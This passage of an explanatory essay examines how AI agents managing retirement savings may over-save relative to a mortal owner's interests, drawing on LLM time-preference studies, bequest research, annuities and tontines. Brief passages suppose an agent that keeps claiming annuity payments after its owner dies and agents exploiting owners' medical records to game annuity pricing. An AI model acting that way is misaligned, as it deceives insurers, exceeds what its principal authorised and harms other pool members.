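The models are more patient than people on this test, but still very impatient by the standards of any financial market. Someone who really valued next year's $100 at $63 would borrow on a credit card to spend more today and would never save for retirement. The advice in the simulations instead implies that $100 next year is worth slightly more than $100 now.

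Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens out, which removes some of the contradiction. With k at 0.0016, a delay from today to next year cuts the value of a reward by more than a third, but a delay from the 45th year to the 46th cuts it by only about 2%. An agent that discounted this way could be impatient about next month and still see little difference between paying its owner in 2071 and reinvesting until 2072. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that whether AI models follow this curve is an open question. Even if they do, hyperbolic discount rates stay above zero, so they can't explain the negative rates in the advice study.

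Some models may have no stable time preference to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several open-weight (downloadable) models choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, varying the amounts and extending the delays to six months. A person with ordinary preferences wants a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models showed no such pattern, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait. Only Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, roughly followed the ordinary pattern, and its preferences changed when the researchers turned its step-by-step reasoning on or off. Rios-Sialer and colleagues similarly found that writing out their reasoning made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

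This casts doubt on any single value of k for an AI model, because the scoring method will produce a k from 27 answers even if they follow no consistent preference. Tak and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, so their results may not apply to the systems a brokerage would use.

Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is closer to the problem of the mortal owner. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, so the larger sum would arrive too late to be useful. The small model they studied most closely, a version of Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely depending on the order of the options. The leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases,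 although the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a crude rule that failed over longer periods.

Death is a deadline of this kind, except that nobody knows the date. The results suggest that a leading model can avoid saving money for a time when its owner can't use it if the question states the time limit, but ordinary prompts about retirement seldom do.

### Would an agent do the same with real money?

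In a questionnaire, a model chooses for itself, but it has no use for the money. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning Qwen3-4B produced when offered $20 or $30. It went back and forth over whether the right answer was "Indifferent", since an AI cannot receive money, before choosing $30. Such answers may reflect what a model has learned about questionnaires more than how it would manage an account.

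The direct evidence is also a reason not to use quiz answers as a forecast. The quizzes imply a discount rate of at least 58% a year, while the advice implies one below zero. The two studies used different models, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap is far too large to ignore. People show a similar gap, since few of those with a k of 0.013 run their finances as though money lost more than four-fifths of its value in a year.

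Advice is a better guide, because it concerns somebody else's money and covers the decisions an agent would make. Human advisers are the natural comparison, since they also choose for someone else and many recommend the same 4% rule. They have a reason to be cautious, because they will hear complaints from a client who runs out of money at 88 but not from one who dies at 80 with $2 million. AI models learn from a lot of text written by and for such advisers, and may have picked up their caution without anyone intending it. If so, human advisers were already creating part of the surplus, and an AI agent would apply the same caution more widely and consistently.

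Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured what would happen if people followed the AI's recommendations, not whether people do follow them. They cite early evidence that customers of one AI-powered investment adviser did act on its recommendations. If an agent had authority over the account, it would no longer matter whether the user followed advice. An experiment in which such agents managed real savings for elderly owners would be more informative than another questionnaire.

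Developers could also set an agent's patience deliberately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to the internal activity of their small model, which multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term option over a short-term one by about 3.4. They could also push it towards short-term options. Stronger signals made its writing worse. The technique is at an early stage, but it suggests that excessive patience is not fixed in these systems.

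### What carries over when a new model takes over

No current model will still be managing the woman's money in 2071. GPT-5.2, released in 2025, was OpenAI's latest model when Choukhmane and colleagues ran their main analysis. By July 2026 they had repeated the work on a successor, GPT-5.6 Terra. If her provider changed models only once a year, 45 models would manage her account before she died.

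The excess saving persisted in a newer model. The discount factor implied by its advice fell only from 1.034 to 1.032, and it relied on the same rules of thumb for saving and withdrawals. Later models may do better, particularly if developers test for this, but a bias that comes from decades of published financial advice can reappear in any model trained on that advice.

The simulations also show that wealth can keep growing even when the AI adviser has no memory of earlier years. GPT-5.2 made every recommendation in response to a fresh query, and only the person's circumstances and balances carried over, so each simulated person in effect had a new adviser every year for up to 68 years. Wealth grew because each new adviser started from the existing balance and told the person to add to it or withdraw very little.

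The new advisers also did little with the investments they took over. GPT-5.2 usually recommended where to put new savings and left the existing ones alone, so the mix of stocks and bonds drifted with the market. It did this even when the researchers gave it full details of the portfolio. The woman's last model would probably also leave alone the shares that her first one bought.

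## How much do people want to leave behind?

*Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018) reports that about two-thirds of older Americans surveyed in 1992 called leaving an inheritance somewhat or very important.

An agent also has to know how much comfort the woman would give up for her daughter's inheritance. Her savings so far are a poor guide, because people also hold on to money for reasons unrelated to their heirs.

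### Why people die with money

Economists have five main explanations, and each would have the agent do something different.

The woman may care about her daughter's welfare much as she cares about her own. In a well-known 1974 model by the economist Robert Barro, each generation cares about the next in this way, so a family behaves like one person who never dies. An agent acting for such an owner should watch the daughter's finances as well as the mother's. It should save more if the daughter loses her job and less if she becomes rich, and it should often give her money at 35, when she is short of it, rather than at 60. Few parents seem to behave quite like this. An altruistic parent should leave more to a poorer child than to a richer one, but *To Leave or Not To Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2005) cites a study of US tax records that found evidence against that pattern.

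She may instead enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a warm glow. She then cares about the size of the gift, so the agent should set aside a certain sum or share and can ignore how the daughter is doing.

Some parents may also use the prospect of an inheritance to reward children who visit and look after them. An agent saving for such a parent should keep the money in the parent's name until the parent dies, since a child who already has it has less reason to visit. If such bargains were common, parents with children nearby should be more likely to save for bequests. Kopczuk and Lupton found that each extra child living within ten miles raised the likelihood by only about five percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

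A fourth group of savers doesn't want to leave anything behind but is afraid of living to 100 or needing expensive care. Lockwood notes that more than half of 50-year-old Americans will live in a nursing home, and that a year in one cost about $84,000 in 2010. For these owners, the agent should hold a reserve, reduce it as the remaining risk falls, and buy insurance if that costs less than holding the reserve.

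Finally, some people value wealth itself. The economist Christopher Carroll has used this idea to explain why the rich save so much. Kopczuk and Lupton quote an earlier writer, Cooper, who thought that beyond a certain point the real value of more wealth is "power, control, and security". This motive would fit with another finding they cite, that very rich Americans seldom give much away before they die, even when doing so would reduce the tax on their estates. An agent that never spent anything might suit such an owner while she lived. But her enjoyment ends when she dies, so this motive gives the agent no reason to keep accumulating wealth afterwards.

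### Do parents save more than people without children?

If people save for their children, retired parents should run down their wealth more slowly than retired people without children. Hurd (1986), in *Savings and Bequests*, tested this with a survey that followed about 11,000 US households from 1969 to 1979. Counting only retired people and leaving out the value of their homes, Hurd found these changes in real wealth over the ten years:

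| | With living children | Without living children |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | −16.8% | −1.7% |
| Single people | −38.0% | −32.6% |

Parents spent their money faster than people without children. They had also started with less, which could have distorted the comparison, so Hurd compared households within groups that had similar wealth and pensions. Couples with children saved at a higher rate than couples without in 33 of 80 comparisons, and single parents saved at a higher rate than single people without children in 42 of 80. Chance alone would give about 40 in each case. Hurd concluded that there was no evidence of a bequest motive, though the very rich, whom the survey didn't cover, might have one.

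The test shows that having children makes little difference to how fast retired people spend. But people without children can also save to leave money to nieces, friends or charities, so the test doesn't show that nobody saves for heirs. In Lockwood's data, more than half of the people without children said leaving an inheritance was important to them.

Kopczuk and Lupton therefore dropped the assumption that only parents want to leave money. They studied 1,126 single, retired Americans aged about 70 and over, and worked out what each had spent between 1995 and 2000. They used a model derived from Yaari's to predict what each person would have spent with and without a bequest motive, given the person's wealth, pension and risk of death. They then looked for the mix of people with and without the motive that best explained the spending, without assigning anyone to either group in advance.

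About three-quarters of the sample seemed to have a bequest motive, and having one reduced spending by about 25% on average. The likelihood of having one was 79% for people with children and 63% for people without. When the researchers instead assumed that all parents and only parents had the motive, its estimated effect on spending shrank to 0.2% and the model fitted the data far worse. Hurd's method had probably hidden a real motive because both groups, parents and non-parents, included people who had it.

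Kopczuk and Lupton estimate that single people in this age group will leave 78% of their wealth to others, and that 53% of this is due to a bequest motive. So out of every $100 they own, they will pass on about $41 because they want to and $37 because they die before spending it.

The $41 figure may be too high. The method detects people who spend less than their circumstances would suggest, so it can't distinguish those who want to leave money to people they love from those who simply like being rich. Fear of medical bills could also have inflated the figure, although the researchers found little sign of it. People who thought medical costs might exhaust their savings were not significantly more likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive.

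### One reserve, two purposes

Precaution and generosity are hard to tell apart because the same dollar can serve both. Suppose the woman keeps $200,000 that she could have spent. If she needs two years in a nursing home, the money will pay for most or all of it; otherwise, her daughter will inherit it. We can't tell her motive from her savings alone, because she would have kept the $200,000 even if she had cared about only one of these outcomes.

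The newest estimates use a much more detailed model to separate the two motives. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, followed 4,634 retired US households from 1996 to 2014, including 1,388 couples. In a 2023 revision, they estimated the deliberate share of all bequests at 44%, a little below Kopczuk and Lupton's 53%. They published the final version in 2025, with the same main finding that richer households and couples save more for bequests while most households save more for medical expenses.

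Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the model. When one member of a couple died, the household's wealth fell by about $160,000 more than the wealth of similar couples in which both survived. Medical costs explained only about 14% of the drop. On average, $87,000 went to heirs other than the surviving spouse, mostly in large gifts from a minority of couples. These gifts are probably intentional, since the couple could have left everything to the survivor, who might still need it. People without children made them more often than parents did.

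The researchers then removed each reason for saving from the model and recalculated how much wealth retired households would hold:

| Removed from the model | Poorer households (25th percentile) | Richer households (75th percentile) | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bequest motives | +7.5% | −7.5% | −14.8% |
| Medical costs | −60.0% | −0.4% | −3.1% |
| Both | −62.5% | −42.3% | −42.5% |

Removing both has more than twice the effect of removing each separately and adding the results. Without medical costs, richer people would still keep their money for their heirs. Without heirs in mind, they would still keep it for the nursing home. Only when both reasons disappear do they spend it. (Poorer households hold slightly more without bequest motives because a dying spouse then leaves everything to the survivor.)

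The difference between the rows may matter more to an agent than the overall 44%, because an agent that treated every customer as average would be wrong about most of them. A poorer retiree who holds on to her savings is probably worried about medical bills, while a richer one is more likely to be thinking of her heirs as well.

Lockwood separated the motives another way, by looking at insurance as well as saving. People who save only because they fear the cost of care should want insurance that pays for it, since they could then spend the rest of their money. People who also want to leave a bequest have less to gain from insurance, because any savings they don't need go to someone they care about.

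Lockwood studied 3,386 single retirees between 1998 and 2008. Among those in their seventies at the start, only 5.6% had long-term care insurance, and only 12.5% of the richest quarter did. A model without bequest motives predicted 15.3% overall and 49.7% in the richest quarter. When Lockwood adjusted that model to match how much the typical retiree saved, it predicted that 40% would be insured. A model with bequest motives predicted 4.3% and also matched the pattern of saving. Bequest motives may also help explain why few people buy annuities.

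This is good evidence that fear of medical costs can't be the whole explanation, but weaker evidence of how much people want to leave, because there are other reasons to avoid the insurance. Lockwood's model accounts for its high price (about 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premiums) and for the public programme that pays for care once people have run out of money. But the model can't distinguish retirees who distrusted insurers, or had never seriously considered a policy, from those who were thinking of their heirs.

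### A bequest in the spending rate

The earlier formula for the woman's spending rate, m = ρ + λ, assumed that she didn't care what happened to her money after her death. To change that, suppose she values leaving wealth W at b × ln(W). The number b measures the strength of her wish in years. Leaving her daughter 1% more is worth as much to her as spending 1% more herself for b years. With logarithmic utility and a constant death risk, her plan now has to maximise the sum, over all future dates, of

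e^(−(ρ+λ)t) × [ln c(t) + λ × b × ln W(t)]

The bequest term contains λ because that is her chance, in any one year, of dying and leaving the money.

Now give her 1% more wealth today. She can spend 1% more at every future date and leave 1% more whenever she dies. After discounting, her own remaining life counts for 1/(ρ + λ) years. The bequest counts for b years multiplied by λ/(ρ + λ), which is the weight of a benefit that arrives at her death. Together, her wealth has to serve

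A = (1 + λb)/(ρ + λ)

years. On her best plan, the last dollar she spends now does as much good as the last dollar she keeps. The dollar she spends is worth 1/c and the dollar she keeps is worth A/W, so c = W/A. Her spending rate is therefore

m = (ρ + λ)/(1 + λb)

If b is zero, this is the old formula. If ρ and λ are both 2%, her own life counts for 25 years and the bequest adds half of b:

| Strength of bequest motive (b) | Years her wealth has to serve | Spending rate (m) | First-year spending on $1 million | Share she can expect to consume |
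|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4% | $40,000 | 67% |
| 24 | 37 | 2.7% | $27,000 | 57% |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | $20,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 75 | 1.3% | $13,300 | 40% |
| 350 | 200 | 0.5% | $5,000 | 20% |

The row for b = 50 describes Barro's kind of family, in which the woman cares about her daughter, her granddaughter and everyone after them as much as she cares about herself, and discounts their spending at the same 2% a year. Someone in the family will always be alive to use the money, so the inheritance covers 1/ρ, or 50, discounted years. She should spend 2% of her money a year, half of what she would spend if she had no heirs.

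In this case, her risk of death doesn't affect how much she should spend. If b equals 1/ρ, the formula gives m = ρ for any λ, so she should spend 2% at both 45 and 90. An agent that ignored her death but used her discount rate would manage her money optimally. Ignoring death is therefore a mistake only if she cares less about her descendants than about herself, or wants to leave a different kind of bequest.

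The agent in the earlier example still saves too much for her. She would need b = 350 to want its spending rate of 0.5%. She can expect to consume 20% of her wealth under the agent and 50% under her own plan, so the surplus is 30% of her wealth, down from 47% when she had no heirs in mind. Full concern for an endless line of descendants can justify halving her spending, but the agent cuts it to an eighth.

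Her b could reach 350 in unusual cases. In this model b grows with the number of family lines. If she cared about each child's line as much as herself, two children would give b = 100 and seven would give b = 350. Her b could also reach 350 if she discounted her descendants' welfare much less than her own. But for any finite b the spending rate stays above zero, so no ordinary wish to provide for a family can justify an agent that never spends.

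Real bequest motives seem far weaker than a b of 350 implies. Lockwood's estimates imply that a person in her last year of life would spend about $17,000 on herself before leaving anything, and would then leave 96% of the rest. Someone with logarithmic utility who left 96% of her money and spent the other 4% would have a b of about 24. This conversion is rough because Lockwood's retirees dislike uneven spending more than logarithmic utility implies.

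The $17,000 also points to a gap in the formula, which treats the daughter as if she had no income of her own. If she earns a good salary, a small inheritance makes little difference to her, and her mother should spend more than the formula suggests. De Nardi and colleagues likewise estimate that a single person who knew she was about to die would leave nothing if she had less than about $30,000.

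### What the owner would have to tell the agent

People don't know their own b, so an agent would have to ask about it indirectly. It could ask the woman how much she would spend and how much she would leave if she had $500,000 and one year to live. On Lockwood's estimates, a typical answer would be to spend about $36,000 and leave about $464,000. The question works because it removes the fear of running out, so any money she doesn't spend is money she wants to leave to somebody else.

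The agent would also need to know whether she wants to leave a fixed sum or a share of what she has, because the choice can greatly affect her income. Suppose she has $1 million and wants her daughter to receive at least $200,000. At a 5% return, the agent can set that money aside, pay her the $10,000 of interest each year and spend the other $800,000 at her usual 4%. Her first-year income would be $42,000, slightly more than the $40,000 she would get with no bequest, though it would grow more slowly later. If she tells the agent that her family matters to her as much as she does, her income would be $20,000. If she tells it to leave as much as possible, which many parents might say without thinking, an agent that took this literally would give her nothing.

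An owner who wants to leave money to her daughter would have to tell her agent whether a better nursing home or the inheritance comes first if she needs care. She should also say who gets the money if her daughter dies before her, and whether her daughter may have some of it early. If the money is a reward for looking after her, she has to tell the agent that too, even though it is awkward to put in writing. The agent also needs an instruction to pay the money out when the owner dies.

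Her answers will change, perhaps because a grandchild is born with a disability or she quarrels with her daughter. If the agent asked her only once, when she opened the account at 40, it would still be following those answers when she was 80.

### What her past saving can't show

An agent that skipped these questions and inferred the answers from her bank records would have the same problem as the economists, with data on one household instead of thousands.

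Suppose two women each have $1 million and a 2% risk of dying each year. One has a discount rate of 2% and cares about her descendants as much as herself. The other has no heirs and a discount rate of zero, so her death risk is her only reason to spend sooner. The formula tells both to spend 2% of their wealth a year, so their spending records would look identical. If a doctor then tells each of them that her annual death risk has risen permanently to 10%, the woman with descendants should keep spending $20,000 a year, while the woman without heirs should raise her spending to $100,000. An agent that wrongly assumed the second woman cared about descendants would keep her on a fifth of what she could afford for the rest of her life.

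More data doesn't necessarily solve this. Lockwood's model fitted retirees' behaviour best with a discount rate of about 19% a year, but it fitted almost as well with a rate of 2.6% and a different level of risk aversion. The estimated bequest motive was similarly strong in both cases, but only because Lockwood had data on insurance as well as saving, for people at every level of wealth.

People's own expectations also often disagree with what their spending suggests. Kopczuk and Lupton identified people in their sample whose spending fitted a bequest motive better than no bequest motive. In the survey, 44% of these people put their chance of leaving more than $10,000 below one in five. Some of them may have wanted to leave money but doubted that they could. Others were probably just careful, and an agent guided by their spending would have gone on saving for heirs they didn't have in mind.

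If the woman already gives her daughter money every year, or has named her in a will, that is stronger evidence that she wants to leave her money than a large balance is. The most informative choices are those where caution and generosity would lead her to do different things, such as whether to buy insurance against the cost of care. Even then, she may lack insurance simply because she never got round to buying it.

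The inference gets worse once an agent controls the spending. Suppose one model has held the woman's withdrawals to 0.5% a year for two decades, and a new model then takes over the account. If the new model assumes that she chose that rate herself, and that her discount rate and death risk are both 2%, it will conclude that her b is 350 and that she is extraordinarily devoted to her descendants. To avoid this, the provider would have to record which withdrawals she chose and which an agent chose for her.

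## Can annuities return the surplus to living people?

Annuities can pass the money that dead savers leave unspent to savers who are still alive. In the earlier example, a woman whose plan suited her perfectly could expect to consume only 67% of her wealth. A fair annuity raises that to 100%. But an agent that spends too little can undo this gain, and the money it doesn't spend then goes to strangers instead of her daughter.

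### What one death is worth to nine survivors

Suppose ten women of the same age and health each put $100,000 into a pool for a year. The pool earns 5%, so it holds $1.05 million at the end. One woman has died, and under the rules her family gets nothing. The other nine split the money and get $116,667 each. Each would have had $105,000 if she had invested alone, so the mortality credit is $11,667, a ninth of the dead woman's share.

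If each member has a probability q of dying during the year, a large pool can pay each survivor

(1 + r)/(1 − q)

for every dollar she put in. The credit is whatever this adds to the ordinary 1 + r. With q at 10%, survivors earn 16.7% instead of 5%. At the death rates used earlier for American annuity buyers, they would earn about 5.8% at 65, 12.5% at 85 and 30% at 95.

In a pool of only ten people, there is a 35% chance that nobody dies and so nobody gets a credit. An insurer that sells annuities takes on this risk by promising each buyer a definite income. A tontine is a pool without that guarantee, so its members bear the risk themselves and share whatever money the deaths release. *Retirement Tontines* (Iwry, Haldeman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that payments vary little from expectations once a pool has about 1,000 members.

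### Yaari's theorem

Yaari proved in 1965 that someone who doesn't want to leave a bequest should put all her savings into annuities if they are fairly priced, meaning that the expected payments are worth what she pays. The proof also assumed that her preferences took a particular mathematical form and that her date of death was the only uncertainty.

Davidoff, Brown and Diamond showed in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* that most of these assumptions are unnecessary. If she can buy annuities that pay out whenever she might want the money, their result holds as long as she has no bequest motive and the annuities pay survivors more, after costs, than ordinary investments with the same risk.

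Suppose she wants $100,000 next year if she is alive, and her risk of dying before then is 2%. A bank deposit paying 5% would cost her $95,238 today. A fair annuity would pay 7.1%, but suppose the insurer keeps more than half of the extra return and pays 6%. The annuity would then cost $94,340. She saves about $900 and gives up only money that would have arrived after her death, which she doesn't value.

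The same argument applies to shares. In an earlier draft of the paper, Davidoff, Brown and Diamond (2003) imagine a fund company that offers a second version of each of its funds. The second version periodically divides dead investors' accounts among the survivors, so the survivors always earn more than they would in the original fund, unless higher fees use up the difference.

Reichling and Smetters (2015) note in *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality and Correlated Medical Costs* that, in the standard model, the discount rate affects how much people save but not whether they should put those savings into annuities. So an overly patient agent has as much reason as any other to buy annuities for its owner. An agent that ignores its owner's death altogether would find them even more attractive, because it would treat their higher return as certain.

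An owner who wants to leave something to heirs can keep that money outside the pool. *Modern tontine with bequest* (2019) describes a retiree with two accounts, one that earns mortality credits and one that goes to her heirs. The woman from the previous section has $1 million and wants to leave her daughter $200,000. At a 5% return and a constant 2% death risk, the daughter's money yields $10,000 a year and the other $800,000 buys a level income of $56,000 a year for life. Without an annuity, the woman's income started at $42,000.

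### From 67% to 100%

When deaths occur continuously through the year, a fair pool pays each living member credits at a rate of λ times her balance. In the main worked example, r is 5% and λ is 2%, so she earns 7% for as long as she lives. With logarithmic utility, her best spending rate doesn't depend on the return, so it stays at 4% and she still starts by spending $40,000 a year. But her wealth now grows at 3% a year instead of 1%, so if she is alive after 20 years, she can spend $73,000 a year rather than $49,000.

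For any spending rate m, a surviving member's wealth after t years is W × e^((r+λ−m)t). To find the expected present value of what she spends at that date, multiply by m, by the discount factor e^(−rt) and by her chance of being alive, e^(−λt). Both r and λ cancel, leaving W × m × e^(−mt). The share of her wealth that she can expect to consume is therefore

share = ∫₀^∞ m × e^(−mt) dt = 1

Without the pool, the share of her money she spent was m/(m + λ), and she left the rest at death. In the pool, the money she leaves pays for other members' spending, as theirs pays for hers. With logarithmic utility, $1 million in the pool does her as much good as $1.65 million outside it.

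### The over-patient agent joins the pool

The formula gives 100% for any spending rate above zero, including the 0.5% of the over-patient agent. On paper, the surplus has gone. But the formula adds up payments over all future dates, and most of this agent's payments come very late. The share of present value that the pool pays out after year t is

∫ₜ^∞ m × e^(−ms) ds = e^(−mt)

| Year | Members still alive | Value still unpaid, her own plan (m = 4%) | Value still unpaid, agent's plan (m = 0.5%) |
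|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 13.5% | 2% | 61% |
| 200 | 2% | under 0.1% | 37% |

The agent's plan leaves 61% of the money to be paid after year 100, to the 13.5% of members who are still alive. By then, each of them has an account of about $665 million, or $4.5 million in today's money. A member who dies after 20 years receives $117,000 in present value for her $1 million, compared with $659,000 under her own plan in the same pool.

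The woman's first payment from the agent is still $5,000. The pool makes her better off than she would be with the same agent outside it, because she might live a very long time and eventually become very rich. But her $1 million is worth only as much to her as $490,000 that she managed herself without an annuity.

Her daughter does even worse, because she inherits nothing when the savings are in the pool. Outside it, the agent's excess saving would have left an estate of about $2.5 million if the woman had died after 20 years.

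The other members have no grounds for complaint if the pool calculates its credits properly. *Equitable retirement income tontines* (2016) describes an annuity overlay fund, which divides dead members' money in proportion to each member's balance and death risk. This design works however much members withdraw. An agent that hardly spends builds up a larger balance and collects larger credits, but its owner also forfeits more when she dies.

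### When everyone in the pool has died

No member will be alive to collect payments in year 200. In a closed pool of 65-year-olds whose agents each release 0.5% of the balance a year, deaths move money between accounts but take none out of the pool, so its present value falls by only 0.5% a year. If the last member dies at 105, the pool will have paid out 18% of its value and 82% will be left. Even if one member lives to 125, 74% will be left. The pool nearly doubles the share these retirees could expect to consume without it, which is about 10%, but most of the money never goes to any member.

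If an insurer runs the accounts, it owes nothing once the last customer has died, so it keeps the remainder. An insurer with good life tables would expect this remainder, and competition might force it to offer survivors larger credits in advance. But competition doesn't remove the insurer's share completely. Iwry and colleagues point out that insurers already keep part of the mortality credit as revenue.

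Tontine designs differ in who gets the money left at the end. In the old government tontines, the state kept the investors' capital and paid yearly dividends. Its obligation ended when the last survivor died, according to a Society of Actuaries article (2018). Iwry and colleagues describe a pool that closes when, say, three members remain, who then divide the capital. In *Egalitarian Pooling and Sharing of Longevity Risk*, Dhaene and Milevsky (2024) give an example of a pool of three people with $150 between them and an 8% chance that all three die within the period. If that happens, the government takes the $150, though in their general model the money goes to the tontine's administrator. Under the rule in *Optimal performance of a tontine overlay subject to withdrawal constraints* (2022), the balances would instead go to the members' estates.

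That last paper assumes that the pool is large and always open to new members, so it practically never empties and the question mostly doesn't arise. But in an open pool, each member's unspent balance would pass to others, some of whom joined decades later, and their agents might not spend it either. The credits could also become unfair. The simple rule in *Money-Back Tontines for Retirement Decumulation* (2026) assumes that no one member's expected credit is large enough to matter to the pool. A 110-year-old with several hundred times her original balance could easily break that assumption.

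An ordinary annuity with level payments avoids most of this, because the contract sets the payments and the agent can't lower them. In the worked example, the insurer would pay the woman $70,000 a year for her $1 million. The insurer has to pay her directly, because if the payments go into an account that the agent controls, the agent can release $5,000 to her and invest the other $65,000, and the surplus builds up again outside the annuity.

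### Why the payments must depend on a human life

An AI agent, or a company set up to hold the money, might try to buy an annuity on its own existence. If it can't die, q is zero and the fair return is (1 + r)/(1 − 0), which is the ordinary return with no mortality credit. Iwry and colleagues explain that in a fair tontine, a member's expected gains from other people's deaths must equal her expected losses from her own. A member that never dies has no such losses, so in a fair pool it would get no gains from other members' deaths.

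A pool that treated an undying member as mortal would lose money to it every year. Suppose that member starts with 10% of a closed pool, the human members each have a 2% chance of dying each year, and everyone withdraws at the same rate. If the pool divides forfeited money in proportion to balances, the undying member will hold 23% of the pool after 50 years, 45% after 100 and 86% after 200.

An insurer that sold an ordinary annuity would bear the loss if the payments never ended. At 5% interest and a 2% annual risk of death, a fair price for $70,000 a year for life is $1 million, but paying $70,000 a year forever costs $1.4 million. The issuer of a tontine is much safer. In *Adverse Selection in the Irish Tontines of 1773, 1775, and 1777*, Li and Rothschild (2016) consider a government that sells a tontine to 65-year-olds and then finds that medicine has cured death. At a 5% discount rate,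 the government loses less than 15% of the expected value, because all the extra payments come at least 40 years later.

So the payments have to stop when the woman dies, even if her agent's account stays open, and someone other than the agent has to confirm that she is alive. The administrators of the Irish tontines struck off anyone whose payments had gone unclaimed for three years in a row. That rule would not stop payments to an AI agent that kept claiming on time after its owner's death.

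### The girls of Geneva

Making payments depend on a human life isn't enough if the buyer can choose whose life it is. In the eighteenth century the French government raised money by selling life annuities, all at a single rate according to STUMP's blog post *Mortality with Meep* (2018). Investors could buy annuities that depended on someone else's life. In the 1770s, according to Lapham's Quarterly, a group of Genevan bankers bought contracts on the lives of thirty wealthy young girls from their city. Other investors joined in, and by 1789 France owed a significant part of its debt on these thirty lives. The revolutionary politician Pierre-Joseph Cambon took the scheme as proof of the old government's "imbecillity", according to *The "Thirty Maidens of Geneva"* (2017), a post on a history blog.

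The bankers' claim could pass to partners and heirs for as long as the girls survived, so the bankers did not need to live long themselves. An agent's account can outlast its owner in much the same way. The state charged the bankers as though the payments depended on the life of an ordinary buyer of middle age or older.

Li and Rothschild measured what a similar scheme earned in Ireland. In 1777 a Genevan syndicate chose 50 girls aged seven or younger for a class of the Irish tontine open to anyone under 20. The syndicate's shares returned about £1.05 in present value for each pound invested, while shares on people from outside Geneva returned £0.97. The Genevans' participation made almost no difference to the Irish government's cost of raising the money, so the loss fell on the other investors, whereas taxpayers bore it with the French annuities.

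Most of the Genevans' advantage came from outliving other people of the same age and sex, rather than from choosing better ages or choosing girls. Li and Rothschild can't tell whether the bankers picked unusually healthy children or paid to keep them healthy, and they had to estimate some of the early death dates. Either way, a modern insurer would need to base the contract on the principal's own life and set the price by her actual age and, ideally, her health.

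### Why so few people buy annuities

In 1927 the insurance professor Solomon Huebner asked why anyone would live on $600 a year of interest from $20,000 when the same money would buy a 65-year-old $1,600 a year for life. *The Annuity Puzzle Revisited* (Hershfield, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US consumers say they would like to buy an annuity to avoid running out of money, but only about 12% do. Americans spend about $15 billion a year on the simplest kind, which turns a lump sum into an income for life, and $500 billion on other products called annuities, many of which their owners never convert into an income. According to Brookings' *Strategies to restore lifetime income to retirement plans*, about 6% of older Americans receive private annuity income.

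Economists call this gap between theory and behaviour the annuity puzzle. Some reasons for not buying are rational. People may want to leave a bequest or keep cash for emergencies, and Social Security already gives most American retirees an income for life. Annuities also cost more than is fair for someone with an average life expectancy, because people who expect to live long are the most likely to buy them and insurers charge accordingly. Few contracts keep up with inflation, and buyers have to trust the insurer to stay solvent for decades.

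Other explanations involve mistakes. Many people see an annuity as a gamble in which they lose their savings if they die early. At least 60% of those who buy the simplest kind add a refund feature, which protects their heirs but reduces the mortality credit. *Failures of Contingent Reasoning in Annuitization Decisions* (Luttmer, de Oliveira and Taubinsky, 2025) finds that people underestimate how much an annuity reduces their need for other savings, and that many more choose annuities when this connection is made more obvious. General financial knowledge seems to matter less. *How Do Financial and Longevity Literacy Affect Annuity Demand?* (Brown, 2026) finds only a weak and inconsistent link between such knowledge and buying an annuity.

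Reichling and Smetters have the most serious objection to Yaari's advice. In Yaari's model, a person's death risk rises with age on a schedule known in advance, but in theirs she can fall ill without warning. Illness shortens her expected life, which makes her annuity worth less, and it often brings large bills at the same time. Suppose the woman has put her $1 million into an annuity that pays $70,000 a year, and a diagnosis permanently raises her death risk from 2% to 10%. The annuity's value falls from $1 million to about $467,000, just when she may need to pay for care. Ordinary savings would have kept their value. In Reichling and Smetters' more realistic simulations, a new retiree's annuity can lose 35% of its value after such a shock.

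Reichling and Smetters calculate that between 64% and 76% of households should hold no annuities, even at fair prices and with no bequest motive. Many younger households should instead buy life insurance, because their mortality credit would be tiny and their health is still uncertain. When they add management fees and bequest motives, about nine in ten households hold no annuities. Davidoff and colleagues had found that large medical bills late in life could make annuities more attractive, because annuities leave survivors with more money to pay those bills. The two papers differ mainly over whether the illness that causes the bills also shortens the patient's life. It often does, so Reichling and Smetters probably describe a typical household better.

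A March 2026 survey of the research argues that economists should stop treating low annuity ownership as a puzzle, at least for annuities that start paying at once. It lists nine assumptions behind Yaari's result and finds that none holds without qualification. Many current retirees already have 50% to 75% of their resources in lifetime income from Social Security and pensions. When the theory accounts for bequests, medical costs and changes in health, it predicts ownership roughly as low as researchers observe.

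This is convincing for the average household but less so for people whose agents are likely to build up a large surplus. Social Security is a small part of the wealth of someone who retires with $2 million, and Davidoff and colleagues found it hard to explain why almost nobody in that position buys an annuity. In Reichling and Smetters' own model, annuities are a good choice for wealthy people whose possible care costs are small compared with their assets. The 2026 survey also doesn't establish which households would gain from buying more.

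An AI agent could correct some of the mistakes, since it can easily work out how much less its owner needs to save once she has an income for life. It might also raise annuity prices. An agent with access to her medical records could buy an annuity when she was healthy and avoid buying one when she was ill. If many agents did this, insurers would be left with the longest-lived customers, as the French treasury was with the girls of Geneva, and would have to charge everyone more.

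## Who owns what the agent holds once the principal is dead?

Few people buy annuities, so most of the money an agent keeps from its owner will still be there when she dies. Suppose the woman in our example dies in 2071 with $2 million, of which $800,000 is surplus that she would have spent if she had managed the money herself. Who gets the money depends on whether she left it in an ordinary brokerage account, put it in a trust, moved it into a company, or gave her agent the only keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

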